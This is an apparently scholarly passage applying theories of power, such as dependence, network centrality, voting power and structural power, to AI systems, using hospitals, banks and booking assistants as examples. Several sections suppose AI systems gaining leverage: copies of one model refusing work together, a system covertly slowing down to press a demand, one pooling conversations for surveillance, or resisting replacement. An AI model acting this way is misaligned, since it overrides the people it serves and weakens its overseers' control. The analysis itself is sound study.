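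The weaker parties can form a coalition so that the stronger one has no one else to deal with. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world this way. If forty hospitals negotiated as one, a supplier that refused their terms would lose all forty. People who use an AI system alone at home would find this much harder, since they don't know who the other users are.

Emerson also traced authority to coalitions. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors back the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the other professors would side with their colleague. An AI system's permissions could work similarly. A hospital might authorise its diagnostic system to order a second scan, and the staff would expect a reluctant colleague to carry out the order. But they would back the colleague if the system ordered something outside its remit,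 as long as they still knew enough to recognise such an order.

### Dependence between organisations

Organisations can depend on one another much as people do. Scott and Davis credit Jeffrey Pfeffer with extending Emerson's idea from individuals to organisations. This became resource dependence theory, which *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) presents as an account of how outside constraints affect what organisations do.

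One of the main concepts in resource dependence theory is criticality. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource is critical if the organisation could not keep functioning without it, even if it makes up a tiny share of costs. Electricity is a small item in a law firm's budget, but the office would close without it. Likewise, a firm's spending on AI is a poor guide to how much it depends on AI. TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory* lists importance and alternatives as factors in dependence, as Emerson did, and adds discretion over the resource. A water company may supply something every household needs, but it can't use that need to make demands if the law forbids it to cut anyone off.

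Much of the theory concerns how managers escape dependence. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise its advice as choosing the least constraining method that works. A bank that relied on one AI supplier could adapt the tactics they list. It could keep a second supplier, join other banks in an industry association, set up a joint venture with the supplier, or offer one of the supplier's executives a seat on the bank's board. As a last resort, it could buy the supplier. Davis and Cobb note that dependence can also be mutual. General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, which had few other large buyers.

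Dependence on outsiders also shifts power inside an organisation. Nienhüser reports Pfeffer and Salancik's hypothesis that the departments best able to deal with the organisation's critical problems gain power, and then try to keep it by influencing what information the organisation looks for. In the hospital, the department that runs the diagnostic system might gain influence while the radiologists lose it. That department would have little reason to commission a study of how the hospital could manage without the system.

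Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed, although it does not predict when an organisation will comply with a demand or resist it. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) examined every study published in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011 that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book. Most cited it only in passing, but research on mergers, alliances, company boards and executive turnover had largely supported hypotheses drawn from it.

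Davis and Cobb are more cautious about the original evidence, which compared whole industries and may therefore mislead about individual firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik found competitors sharing directors, which American law has forbidden since 1914. They probably found this because their data grouped makers of drugs, soap and paint into a single chemicals industry. Applying the theory to AI raises a further problem, because evidence that firms try to escape dependence on a supplier suggests that they dislike it but does not show how much the supplier could make them do.

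### Dependence on one model and on all of them

Dependence on one AI model is different from dependence on AI models as a class. Suppose five companies now sell diagnostic systems of equal quality, and the hospital could switch between them in a week. Its alternatives to any one system might score 8, which lowers its dependence on that system to 1. But if all five became unavailable, the hospital would need the radiologists it no longer employs, so its dependence on diagnostic systems as a class would still be 8.

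Competition keeps dependence on any one supplier low, but it does not reduce dependence on the technology itself. Rivalry among lift manufacturers stops any one of them from dictating terms to the owner of a forty-storey tower, but the people on the top floor still need a lift. Competition may also increase dependence on AI models as a whole. As rival models become cheaper and better, organisations use them for more tasks, and fewer people keep the skills to do those tasks without them.

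Switching can be hard even when there are several rivals. An assistant that has spent years learning a user's commitments and preferences is hard to replace, even with an equally clever newcomer, and Emerson's account includes that difficulty. Rivals may also share a weakness. If all five diagnostic systems run in the same company's data centres, one fire could leave the hospital with none of them.

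It is less clear who gains power when people depend on a whole class rather than on one member of it. A city depends completely on its bakers, but no baker can dictate to the city while the others keep baking. To gain that power, the bakers would have to become what Emerson calls a collective actor. The five suppliers could do so by forming a cartel, which would give the companies power. The AI systems themselves could gain it only if they coordinated, or at least all refused to work at the same time. Otherwise, people's dependence on AI leaves them vulnerable to an accident but does not put them in any system's power.

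A thousand copies of a model might all refuse the same request without exchanging a message, because they have the same dispositions, whereas a thousand bakers who wanted to strike would have to meet, argue and trust one another. A hospital that buys its main and backup systems from different companies may still depend on a single model, if both systems are built on it.

### What AI systems need from people

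AI systems also depend on people. A system needs electricity, chips, maintenance and permission, and whoever provides them may have power over it.

These needs differ in urgency and in how easily the system could meet them elsewhere. The system stops at once without electricity, but without new chips it could carry on until the old ones failed. A model that runs in six data centres does not depend much on any one power company, though it may depend heavily on the few firms that make advanced chips. Losing permission, such as access to the hospital's scans, may not stop the system from running.

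An AI system may need technicians without needing any particular one. If one technician refuses to replace a broken part, the company that runs the data centre can send another. The technicians' power over the system therefore depends on whether they, or the people who employ them, can act together.

Using that power can also hurt the people who hold it. When the hospital first installed the system, it could switch it off and lose only an afternoon's work. Five years later, switching it off might leave urgent scans unread. The system needs electricity as much as before, but the hospital is now less likely to cut off the electricity. If the system does not care whether it is running, the hospital could still stop it but could not bargain with it by threatening to do so.

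### Weber's objection

Max Weber challenged the idea that being needed is enough to give a group power. In his essay *Bureaucracy* (translated 1968), he considered the argument that officials must be growing more powerful because modern states can't do without them, and a similar argument about the working class. He replied that if being indispensable were enough, "the equally 'indispensable' slaves ought to have held this position of power" wherever an economy depended on slave labour.

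Weber wrote that being needed is not decisive for power, which people sometimes misread as a claim that it has nothing to do with power. He went on to say that a fully developed bureaucracy has great power because its officials are trained experts while the ruler is an amateur, and that they add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret.

Emerson's theory partly answers Weber because it counts dependence in both directions. Slaveholders needed the work of enslaved people, but they had the power advantage because they controlled those people's food and safety, and laws and patrols closed off other ways to live. Emerson intended dependence to cover most forms of power, presumably including this kind of coercion. A slaveholder could also buy another worker, and so depended heavily on enslaved people as a class but much less on any one of them.

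The American Civil War shows how that advantage could shrink. In *The General Strike*, a chapter of *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), Du Bois argued that Black workers won the war by transferring their labour from the Confederate planters to the Union army. According to a passage quoted in Corvus Fugit's *1865* (2019), they could also threaten the Confederacy with starvation just by stopping work.

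The Confederacy had depended on this labour all along, but the Union army's camps now gave enslaved people somewhere to go, which is Emerson's second way of restoring the balance. Du Bois stressed that the change did not happen all at once.

The sociologist Frances Fox Piven makes a more general argument in *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (2008). She asks why people without money, status or weapons ever win anything, which lists of powerful people's resources cannot explain. Her answer is "interdependent power", which exists because institutions need the cooperation of the people at the bottom. According to Logos' *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, a review of one of her books, people always have the capacity for this power, and they exercise it when they withhold their labour, stop paying rent or refuse to fight. One obstacle is that they usually have to break rules to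 do so, according to the International Sociological Association's *Public Sociology*.

This suggests replying to Weber that dependence gives a party power only if it is able and willing to withhold what others need. The others must have no easy way to force it to keep providing what they need, and it must be willing to stop in at least some circumstances, even if it never has to. If everyone knows that a nurse would never leave a patient, the hospital may pay her badly however scarce nurses are. She still has the power to walk out, as Morriss could object, even if she would never use it. But this power-to gives her no power over the hospital's managers unless they think she might use it.

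### Obedient and disobedient systems

If an AI system always does what its operators ask, people's dependence on it gives the system itself no power over them, even if every hospital in the country would close without it. The dependence may instead give power to whoever can order the system to stop. Weber observed that a bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it, so an invading army need only replace the top officials and the rest will carry on. An obedient AI system that ran a country's hospitals would be just as useful to whoever captured it.

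An AI system can refuse one party because it obeys another. For example, the supplier might tell the diagnostic system to stop working for any hospital that is late with its payment.

An obedient system can also influence people without withholding anything. The bank's adviser had an M of 0.45, though it never refused a request. Weber's officials also owed much of their power to knowing more than the rulers they served, and a loyal official can steer an ignorant minister through honest advice. The condition about withholding therefore applies to power that comes from dependence, and obedience does not protect people from being persuaded by a system.

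An AI system that is willing to refuse an instruction must also be able to make its refusal effective. If a hospital can restore last month's version or switch to a rival by the evening, the system will be replaced, like an employee who goes on strike alone. Its position is much stronger if the hospital has no alternative, or if copies of the same model refuse everywhere at once. Cases in which companies have withdrawn AI systems give some idea of how well users cope without them.

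To get something from people by refusing to work, a system also has to let them know what it wants. A diagnostic system that secretly slowed down could do serious harm, but the hospital would probably call an engineer because it wouldn't know there was a demand to meet. If the system refused openly, the hospital would learn what it wanted but would also know to start looking for a replacement.

Willingness to refuse is a propensity, so retraining could change how much power a system has over the hospital without changing the system's accuracy or access. A hospital that has tested how well the system reads scans and counted its remaining radiologists still needs to find out whether the system would ever refuse to work, and on whose orders.

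## Power as a place in a network

Emerson's equation describes two parties at a time, but people neither party has met often affect how much the two depend on each other. A tenant can refuse a higher rent if there is an empty flat across the road, but that alternative is worth much less if twenty other people want the flat. Network theorists therefore map who can deal with whom, and try to work out each party's power from its place on the map.

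On a network map, every person, firm or AI system is a point, called a node, and a line joins any two that can deal with each other. A brilliant system and a mediocre one would look identical if they had the same connections.

### Measuring a place

Suppose five traders, Ada, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eva, live in that order along a road, and each can deal only with next-door neighbours. The simplest measure of centrality is degree, the number of direct connections a node has. Ada and Eva have one connection each and the others have two, so degree does not distinguish Cara from Ben and Dan.

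Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. Linton Freeman, who introduced the measure in the 1970s, took it to indicate a potential for controlling communication, since whoever passes on a message can also delay or change it. Suppose five traders are linked in a line, in the order Ada, Ben, Cara, Dan, Eva. For each trader, the other four make six pairs. Cara stands between four of them (Ada and Dan, Ada and Eva, Ben and Dan, Ben and Eva), so her betweenness is 4/6. Ben stands between Ada and each of the other three, so his is 3/6, as is Dan's. Ada and Eva are at the ends of the line, so theirs is 0.

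The sociologist Phillip Bonacich wanted a measure that would also reflect how well placed a node's neighbours are. The formula in Bonacich (1987), *Power and Centrality*, is:

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

- R is a table with a row and a column for every node. It has a 1 where two nodes have a connection and a 0 where they do not.
- The 1 at the end is a column of ones. Multiplying R by it adds up each row, which gives every node's degree.
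- β (beta) sets how much a neighbour's score counts, and whether it counts for or against.
- α (alpha) rescales all the scores together and does not affect their order.
- I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables. The exponent −1 means an inverse, which finds all the scores at once. This is necessary because each score depends on the others.
- c is the resulting list of scores.

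A node's score is α for each of its connections, plus β times the score of each neighbour. The value of β must be small enough that the effects of other nodes fade with distance, which for this road means between about −0.58 and 0.58.

A positive β suits the spread of news, since people hear more if their contacts hear more. Bonacich's innovation was to let β be negative. This suits bargaining in which a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, because it helps to have partners with few other options. The table gives the traders' scores when α is 1.

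| | Ada and Eva | Ben and Dan | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| Bonacich score, β = 0.4 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Bonacich score, β = −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Cara is best placed to hear news, but Ben and Dan are best placed to bargain. If each trader can make one deal a day, Ada, Cara and Eva all need a deal with Ben or Dan, and one of the three will go home with nothing. Ben can always get a deal, because Ada can trade only with him. If Cara turns Ben down, her only alternative is Dan, who can trade with Eva instead.

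So nobody can tell who is powerful from a map of a network without knowing what passes along its lines. Even then, the right β for Bonacich's power measure may be unclear. Rodan, in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, complains that researchers have had little guidance on choosing it. Bonacich conceded that a measure that can reverse its own rankings may look hopelessly ambiguous, but he thought the ambiguity lay in the idea of centrality itself.

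### Experiments on bargaining

Bonacich was trying to explain some surprising experiments. In earlier laboratory studies where groups could communicate only along fixed lines, the most central person usually became the leader. Emerson, Karen Cook and their colleagues tested whether the most central person also had the most power in bargaining.

Their first experiment, in 1978, varied the value of each deal. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), a review of such experiments, describes two versions in which everyone had the same number of possible partners. When all deals had the same value, the difference in earnings between the central person and the rest nearly disappeared. When deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the others, the difference persisted.

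In 1983, Cook, Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned people to places in a five-person network, and each person kept the same place throughout. In each round, a pair could exchange offers on how to divide a fixed number of points. If they didn't agree before time ran out, neither got anything. Each person could make only one deal per round. The researchers also restricted what participants knew, so that a wish to be fair would affect the bargaining less.

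The network was the same as the traders' road, except that the two people at the ends could also deal with each other, for 8 points. Neighbours had 24 points to divide. The people in Ben's and Dan's places got the larger share. According to the figures that Bonacich reproduces, they averaged 13.97 points in deals with the person in the middle, who got 10.03, and 15.43 in deals with the people at the ends, who got 8.57. A negative β predicts this order. Cook and her colleagues had expected the middle and the ends to be equally weak.

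These averages cover only completed deals, so they leave out rounds in which somebody got nothing. The advantage was also fairly modest, at 58% to 64% of the points. It was larger in computer simulations, where the best-placed nodes in a network of thirteen took 19.34 points from the centre and 20 from the edges.

Because the researchers assigned the places at random, there is no reason to think the people in the strong places were better negotiators than the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a place can give someone power without superior ability. It doesn't show that ability is useless. Everyone in the laboratory could understand an offer and make a counter-offer, and random assignment evens out differences in skill but doesn't show what a very skilled bargainer could do from a bad place. Experiments on networks of AI agents can vary both place and ability.

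According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Cook and Gillmore (1984) later tested one of Emerson's four ways to restore the balance in an experiment that let two weak members of a three-person network join forces against the strong one. The weak members tended to do so, especially when the imbalance was severe, and the coalition and the strong member then shared the profits almost equally.

### What the theorists still dispute

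Researchers soon agreed that a person's place in a network affects their power, and began to argue about how to calculate the effect. Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed that two bargainers settle on the division that makes them equally dependent on each other, given their best alternatives. A rival group around David Willer and Barry Markovsky put more weight on exclusion, the risk of ending a round without a partner.

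Willer's group also separated strong power from weak power. In a strong-power network, such as a line of three people, one of the two people at the ends is left out each round, so they keep undercutting each other until the person in the middle gets about 23 of the 24 points. In weak-power networks, the differences in earnings are much smaller.

In 2008, Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared the predictions of ten theories with experimental results. A model that Willer had helped develop came first, and Cook and Yamagishi's theory came ninth. The comparison was therefore not entirely independent, though anyone could check the theories' numerical predictions.

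The order of the deals may matter too. If Cara and Dan agree first, then Ada and Ben can deal only with each other, and Ben loses his advantage for the rest of that round. In 2008, Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt built a theory on this point, arguing that people who foresee such a loss will settle for more equal divisions than other theories predict.

Most of these experiments also used binding agreements, but neighbours who exchange favours have no guarantee of a return. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would exploit a strong network position less when they exchanged favours, and an experiment only partly supported this. Many dealings with an AI assistant resemble favours more than contracts, because users supply personal information without bargaining over what the assistant will do in return.

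The conditions for strong power are more useful here than the exact division of points. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* simulated networks of up to 144 nodes and found that strong power is predicted by some nodes having only one possible partner and by a node's partners being unable to deal with one another. Both would be true of an AI system whose users have no other supplier and no contact with each other.

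### How the Medici took Florence

Cosimo de' Medici's party took over the government of Florence in 1434, and his family dominated the city for three centuries. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) looked for the reason in records of marriages, business deals, loans and friendships among the city's elite. Wealth did not distinguish the Medici party from its opponents, the oligarchs. The median family had 20,874 florins in the Medici party and 21,053 among the oligarchs.

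The Strozzi family had more money than the Medici and more seats in the legislature. But in a much-studied set of marriages between leading families, the Medici have a betweenness of 0.52 and the Strozzi only 0.10. For example, the two shortest paths between the Barbadori and Guadagni families both run through the Medici. The Albizzi lie on only one of them, so they get half the credit for that pair.

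A family's betweenness can change a lot when the network includes more families. In a wider set of marriages, covering about ninety families, the Strozzi have a betweenness of 0.35 and the Medici 0.26. Betweenness is therefore weak evidence for why the Medici won.

Padgett and Ansell's better argument concerns the shape of each party. The Medici family was at the center of its party, and its supporters had hardly any ties to one another. A family that had married into the Medici typically had marriage ties to only two other families, while the in-laws of the leading oligarchs had between four and seven. Much like Ada and Eva on the traders' road, Medici supporters therefore had almost nobody else to turn to.

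The oligarchs had many more ties to one another, but these ties made it harder for them to act together. When their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to bring troops to a square and seize the government, only some came. They consulted one another, and as Albizzi sent for more troops, others changed their minds and drifted away. The Medici's supporters mobilised at once, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice, and the oligarchs gave up without a battle.

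Medici supporters could have reduced their dependence on the family by marrying one another, but they did not, because many belonged to groups that rarely mixed. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newly risen families close to home. The old families looked down on the new ones, and only the Medici had ties to both. This made the Medici brokers, or go-betweens who connect people with no direct contact, and Cosimo's party depended on their brokerage.

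According to Padgett and Ansell, Cosimo did not plan the party that formed around him, and he realized what he could do with it only during a war with Milan. He rarely spoke in public and mostly responded to other people's requests. But the Medici did not get their place by random assignment, as the bargainers in the experiments did. A less patient man might have wasted the same connections, so we cannot tell from this case how much of Cosimo's power came from his place and how much from his skill.

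### Luxembourg's useless vote

A party can also have a formal share in decisions but no power over them. The six founders of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, gave Germany, France and Italy four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Under the main voting rule, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

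Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Each of the other countries had an even number of votes, so this was impossible. A very able minister from Luxembourg might have persuaded other countries to change their votes, but the minister's own vote would not have changed the result.

Suppose a bank combines six fraud-detection models using the same weights and threshold. If an engineer replaced the model in Luxembourg's place with one that never made a mistake, the bank would still block the same payments.

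*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows how much depended on the rules around the vote. Decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal needed the support of at least four countries as well as 12 votes. On these decisions, Luxembourg's support was decisive if Germany, France and Italy were the only other countries in favour, which is one of the 32 ways the other five could vote.

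Luxembourg would have had more power if it had agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands to decide their position by majority and vote together. Whenever its two partners disagreed, Luxembourg would have decided how all five of the group's votes were cast. Under this agreement, its vote would have changed the outcome in 6 of the 32 possible combinations of the other members' votes, as often as Belgium's. Luxembourg also had influence that counting votes would not reveal. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the two sides talking and proposed a compromise.

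Power in a vote resembles power in a network because a voter, such as Luxembourg's minister, and a broker both have power only if other people's results depend on them. Grofman and Owen connected the two by adapting the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a voter is decisive, into a measure of network centrality.

### Hubs and the authority to use them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied network ideas to relations between states in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that the networks carrying money and information around the world tend to develop hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already have. A hub offers two advantages: surveillance, since whoever can look inside it can learn what many others are doing, and a chokepoint, the ability to cut somebody off.

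One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian-based company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because European Union sanctions required it to. In both cases, governments rather than SWIFT decided how to use its place in the network.

Farrell and Newman concluded that to exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use it. A government that has no sanctions office, or whose courts forbid it to inspect payment records, may be unable to exploit a hub that another government could use as a weapon.

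An AI model could be a hub in this sense without being able to exploit its position. Millions of people might tell the same model about their debts, illnesses and business plans. If each conversation is separate, the model cannot access the others from within any one of them, but the company that stores them could search them all. To gain the surveillance advantage itself, the model would need a way to pool information across conversations. To use the chokepoint, it would need to be able to make a refusal effective.

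### AI systems as go-betweens

Some AI systems now stand between people and information. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls these systems algorithmic intermediaries. Someone who asks an assistant about a new tax may get an answer based on five newspaper articles without opening any of them. As more readers do this, the assistant's betweenness rises. It can affect what they learn by leaving something out, as a messenger between traders could.

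Betweenness counts only the shortest paths. If asking the assistant takes ten seconds and opening the newspaper takes twenty, all the shortest paths may run through the assistant, even though readers could easily go straight to the newspaper. The assistant's score then overstates its power. A better test is to remove the assistant from the network and see how much longer the remaining paths are. A reader who still has the newspaper's address would need only ten more seconds, but a small publisher whose readers have all forgotten its name may have no other path to them.

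The bargaining experiments apply more directly to AI systems that stand between buyers and sellers. Suppose two booking assistants each have one family to place, and three guesthouses each have one free room. The first guesthouse deals only with one assistant, the third only with the other, and the second with both. This network has the same shape as the traders' road, with the assistants in Ben's and Dan's places. One room will stay empty, so the guesthouses have a reason to cut their prices, and the one that deals with both assistants should do slightly better than the other two.

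If a third family arrives, every guesthouse can fill its room and the assistants lose most of their advantage. In the experiments, the person in a strong place could make only one deal per round, so that person's time was scarce. An AI system can negotiate with thousands of sellers at once, so its bargaining power has to come from something else that is scarce, such as the families who travel that night. A negative β would be wrong for a service that can supply everyone who asks.

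People can also change the connections in a network. Participants in the experiments had to keep the connections they were given, and a Florentine family could not quickly arrange a new marriage, but a guesthouse may be able to list its room with another assistant in an afternoon. The power of a place in a network therefore depends on how long others would need to form connections that bypass it, which no centrality score includes.

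AI systems also pass work to one another. In one common arrangement, an orchestrating agent gives a task to a manager agent, which divides it between two worker agents. Bonacich analyses a human hierarchy of the same shape and treats β as the probability that a subordinate passes an order on. With α equal to 1, the manager scores 2 because it commands two workers who command nobody. The orchestrator scores 1 + 2β, which gives it less influence than the manager if the manager passes on a fifth of its orders (a score of 1.4) and more if the manager passes on four-fifths (2.6).

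The orchestrator's power thus depends on how the manager behaves, even though the orchestrator's own abilities and place in the network stay the same. Bonacich also warned that his scores leave out differences in rights and duties, the quality of information, and the value of what people offer. The two worker agents will have identical scores even if only one of them has permission to spend the company's money.

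### One model in many places

Network measures treat every node as a separate actor. This was reasonable in laboratory experiments with five strangers, but it may not hold for AI, because companies can run copies of one model at thousands of nodes.

Suppose Ben and Dan each hand their bargaining to a copy of the same model, and both copies refuse any offer below 18 points. Cara could previously turn from one to the other, but now she gets the same answer from both. If the two copies act as one, the map should replace Ben and Dan with a single node connected to Ada, Cara and Eva, which lies between every pair of them. With β at −0.4, Cara's score was twice Ada's or Eva's on the old map, and it is the same as theirs on the new one.

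Copies of one model could also turn weak places into a strong one. If Ada, Cara and Eva all used the same model, the three copies might refuse to undercut one another, as members of a coalition would. Because copies can act alike without communicating, a map of who communicates with whom might not show the coalition.

The bank's six fraud-detection models can be miscounted in the same way. If the three with the smallest weights are copies of one model and see the same data, they will nearly always vote alike. The bank then has four independent voters instead of six. The copies together cast five votes and have as much power as any of the three larger models, because each of the four voters is decisive in three of the eight ways the other three can vote.

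Copies do not always act as one, however. Two copies that work for rival buyers, each told to get the lowest price for its own client, might compete as hard as unrelated systems would. Whether to draw them as one node or two depends on how they act in each situation. The same two copies might bid against each other for a hotel room and yet both refuse to help their clients deceive the hotel.

A regulator that wanted to map an AI market would need to know which model each product runs on. It would also have to test the products together, for example by having several of them bargain with the same seller and checking whether a refusal by one makes refusals by the others more likely.

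## Power built into economies and organisations

In the bargaining experiments, the researchers had the most influence over earnings. They set the rules and never made an offer. A participant in a strong position did well under those rules but could not change them. Economies also have arrangements that favour some parties over others. Political economists call the resulting power structural power, and it often works without any order or threat.

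### Why governments look after business

The political scientist Charles Lindblom asked why reforms that businesses dislike so often fail, even in democracies. His essay *The Market as Prison* (1982, reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers, *The Political Economy*) starts from the fact that market societies divide their largest organising jobs between government officials and business people. The business share includes deciding how much to invest, whom to hire, and how much steel or housing to produce.

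A government can order a tax inspector to visit a factory, but in a market economy it can't order an investor to build one. It has to make building attractive, which Lindblom called inducement.

People therefore do less business when anything makes it less attractive. If a government proposes a higher tax on profits, some firms will cancel expansions that no longer look worthwhile. Fewer people find jobs, and farmers and shops lose customers. Voters blame the government, so ministers lose office while the executives who cancelled the expansions keep their jobs. Ministers can foresee this and may drop the tax before it becomes law. Lindblom thought that merely debating a reform could slow investment.

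Business people don't have to conspire for this to happen. A manager who cancels an expansion may have no interest in politics and only want to run the firm prudently. Lindblom called the effect an "automatic punishing recoil" and contrasted it with a strike. Railway workers can hurt millions of people by stopping the trains, but they have to agree to stop first, which they manage only occasionally. Business people can cut investment without coordinating. In Lindblom's own town, the town and state governments hesitated to stop a chemical plant from giving off fumes that smelled bad and irritated people's eyes, because they feared the plant would move to another state.

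Business does not always win, because firms adapt to some reforms and governments make others acceptable by adding tax relief or loan guarantees. Business people also exaggerate the harm that regulation does. The carmaker Chrysler blamed environmental rules for most of its financial trouble, a claim Lindblom thought was almost certainly wrong.

But an exaggerated warning works as well as a true one if ministers believe it, so this kind of power depends partly on what officials know. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold more capital, although the banks warned that this would reduce lending. The regulators did so partly because officials now took such warnings less seriously and had more expertise of their own.

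### Strange's four structures

Lindblom's business people respond to the rules of a market, but Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, was more interested in who sets those rules. In *Power in The World Economy*, a chapter of her book *States and Markets* (1988), she contrasted structural power with relational power, which is Dahl's power-over. Germany used relational power in 1940 when it made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory.

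Structural power is the power to decide how things are done. Strange's example was the American system for trading grain, in which buyers and sellers can protect themselves against price changes with futures, contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. Even the Soviet Union accepted this system when it bought grain. Nobody had to threaten Moscow, because it needed the grain and had to buy it through the existing market.

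Strange found structural power in four places:

- **Security.** Whoever protects people from violence can also gain a say in other matters, such as who gets food.
- **Production.** Some people decide what a society makes, by what means and for what reward.
- **Finance.** Lenders can create credit without waiting for anyone to save the money first, so whoever controls credit influences which projects go ahead.
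- **Knowledge.** Whoever has knowledge that others want can decide who gets access to it. Priests once had this power over kings, and Strange thought technology was the most sought-after knowledge of her own time.

She pictured the four structures as the faces of a triangular pyramid, each supporting the other three. This was a criticism of Marxists and others who treated production as the base on which everything else rested.

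In all four structures, the powerful party changes the range of choices open to others without appearing to push them towards any one choice. Parents who promise a child a bicycle for studying hard leave the child free to go out and play, but a child who plays now risks losing the bicycle. Similarly, in the 1950s and 1960s, oil companies offered governments royalties much larger than any other income those governments could expect. The governments could refuse, but they would have given up that money. According to Strange, this changed only after the oil-producing states learned about the oil business.

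### Two bank rescues

During the 2008 crisis, the American and British governments wanted to put public money into their large banks, including the healthy ones. If only weak banks took the money, accepting it would be a sign of weakness, and taxpayers would own shares only in the worst banks.

Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural power and bank bailouts*, conclude that the American bailout showed the US government's power over big banks, although many people regard it as proof that the banks dominate the government. Large American banks could not defy their regulators because they expected to earn their future income in the American market. Even healthy banks therefore took part, and taxpayers shared in some of the gains when the banks recovered.

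In Britain, one bank, HSBC, blocked the government's preferred plan. It could do so because it did most of its business in other countries. HSBC's low dependence on Britain mattered more than its importance to the British economy, as Emerson's equation would lead us to expect.

Lindblom described structural power that works automatically, as managers cut investment for their own reasons and governments adjust. HSBC's power was just as structural, since it came from where the bank earned its money, but the bank used it deliberately to resist a particular plan. These cases show that structural power can be used deliberately and that governments can have it too, but two countries in one crisis are too few to show how common deliberate use is.

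Banks can also benefit from doing nothing. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries and concluded that differences in lobbying could not explain why some governments paid more of the cost than others. The financial industry's structural power was greatest when its members collectively did nothing. If the banks do not organise a rescue themselves, the government has to pay for one, because it cannot let the whole banking system fail.

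### Constraint or power?

Some theorists object that when no one has a choice, a structure is a constraint rather than a form of power. Winter stops a farmer from planting wheat, but we don't say that winter has power over the farmer. If managers must cut investment when profits fall to avoid bankruptcy, they are as constrained as the ministers who fear those cuts. Barry would add that owners who get low taxes without asking for them are lucky rather than powerful.

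Lindblom's own argument supports the objection. According to Ferguson and Rogers's introduction to the essay, he thought the recoil would persist, perhaps in a milder form, even if the public owned the factories. That makes it hard to attribute the recoil to today's owners.

One reply is that people inside an economic structure, unlike winter, usually have some choice. A profitable firm can go ahead with an expansion despite a new tax, or offer to stay in return for a subsidy, and HSBC could have accepted the British plan. Strange's examples suggest a second reply, that people made these structures and some people can change the rules.

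So it makes sense to say that a party has power when it could respond in more than one way and other people's options depend on which response it chooses. By this test, the payments program constrains its country without having power over it, because it handles every payment by fixed rules, while the officials who can rewrite those rules do have power. Abizadeh would not accept the test as it stands, since he thinks structural power can work without its holder acting intentionally.

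### When governments adapt to AI systems

Suppose a country's tax office relies on an AI model to check every return. A new privacy bill would remove some of the data the model uses. Officials warn that this would delay refunds by months, so ministers drop the bill. The model made no threat, and nobody had told it about the bill.

In Lindblom's account of recoil, people who dislike a reform respond by doing less. The tax model's work would get worse without the data, even if the model had no likes or dislikes. If reforms to electricity supply, land for data centres and copyright had similar effects, a government could end up rearranging much of its policy around keeping AI systems running. Whether this would give the systems power or only make them a constraint depends on whether they could respond to a reform in more than one way.

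Such adaptation is likely only where an AI system has become infrastructure. Francisco Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* gives three signs of this: people organise their practices around the system, need access to it to take part in some activity, and could not replace it without serious disruption. Better models may attract more users, but even a mediocre model would show all three signs if every tax office had built its procedures around it.

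Herrera applies Strange's theory to AI by asking who controls what gets built, how organisations use it, who finances it and under what rules it operates. He compares Spain, which has supercomputers and the backing of European Union regulations, with Chile, a leader in AI within Latin America. Both depend on foreign chips, cloud services and advanced models, so a country can adopt AI widely without controlling it. Herrera uses these cases to illustrate his conceptual framework, not to test it.

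His framework also allows for something like Lindblom's recoil. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to raise productivity later, so a change in expectations can affect construction long before anyone knows how productive the technology is. A minister who fears losing a planned data centre is responding to a forecast, as Lindblom's ministers did. But Herrera also counts governance as a form of structural power, because rules on safety, liability and access determine who may use AI and at what cost.

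TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* proposes treating computing power as a fifth structure alongside Strange's four, or as the material base on which those four (security, production, finance and knowledge) increasingly depend. The second proposal revives the layered model that Strange rejected, with computing instead of production at the base. She would probably have answered that data centres also need credit, military protection and engineers who know how to build them. She classed energy and transport as secondary structures shaped by the main four, and computing could belong with them.

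According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for advanced AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost every other state depends on foreign companies for access to these models. To keep that access, a state may have to accept conditions such as limits on working with Chinese technology firms, as the United Arab Emirates did in a partnership with the United States.

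*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that depending on foreign providers can narrow a government's choices even when nobody sets conditions. It describes this as asymmetric interdependence and warns against calling it supremacy, since the United States itself relies on Asian factories to make and package chips. These positions can change, because governments from the European Union to South Korea are now paying for their own factories.

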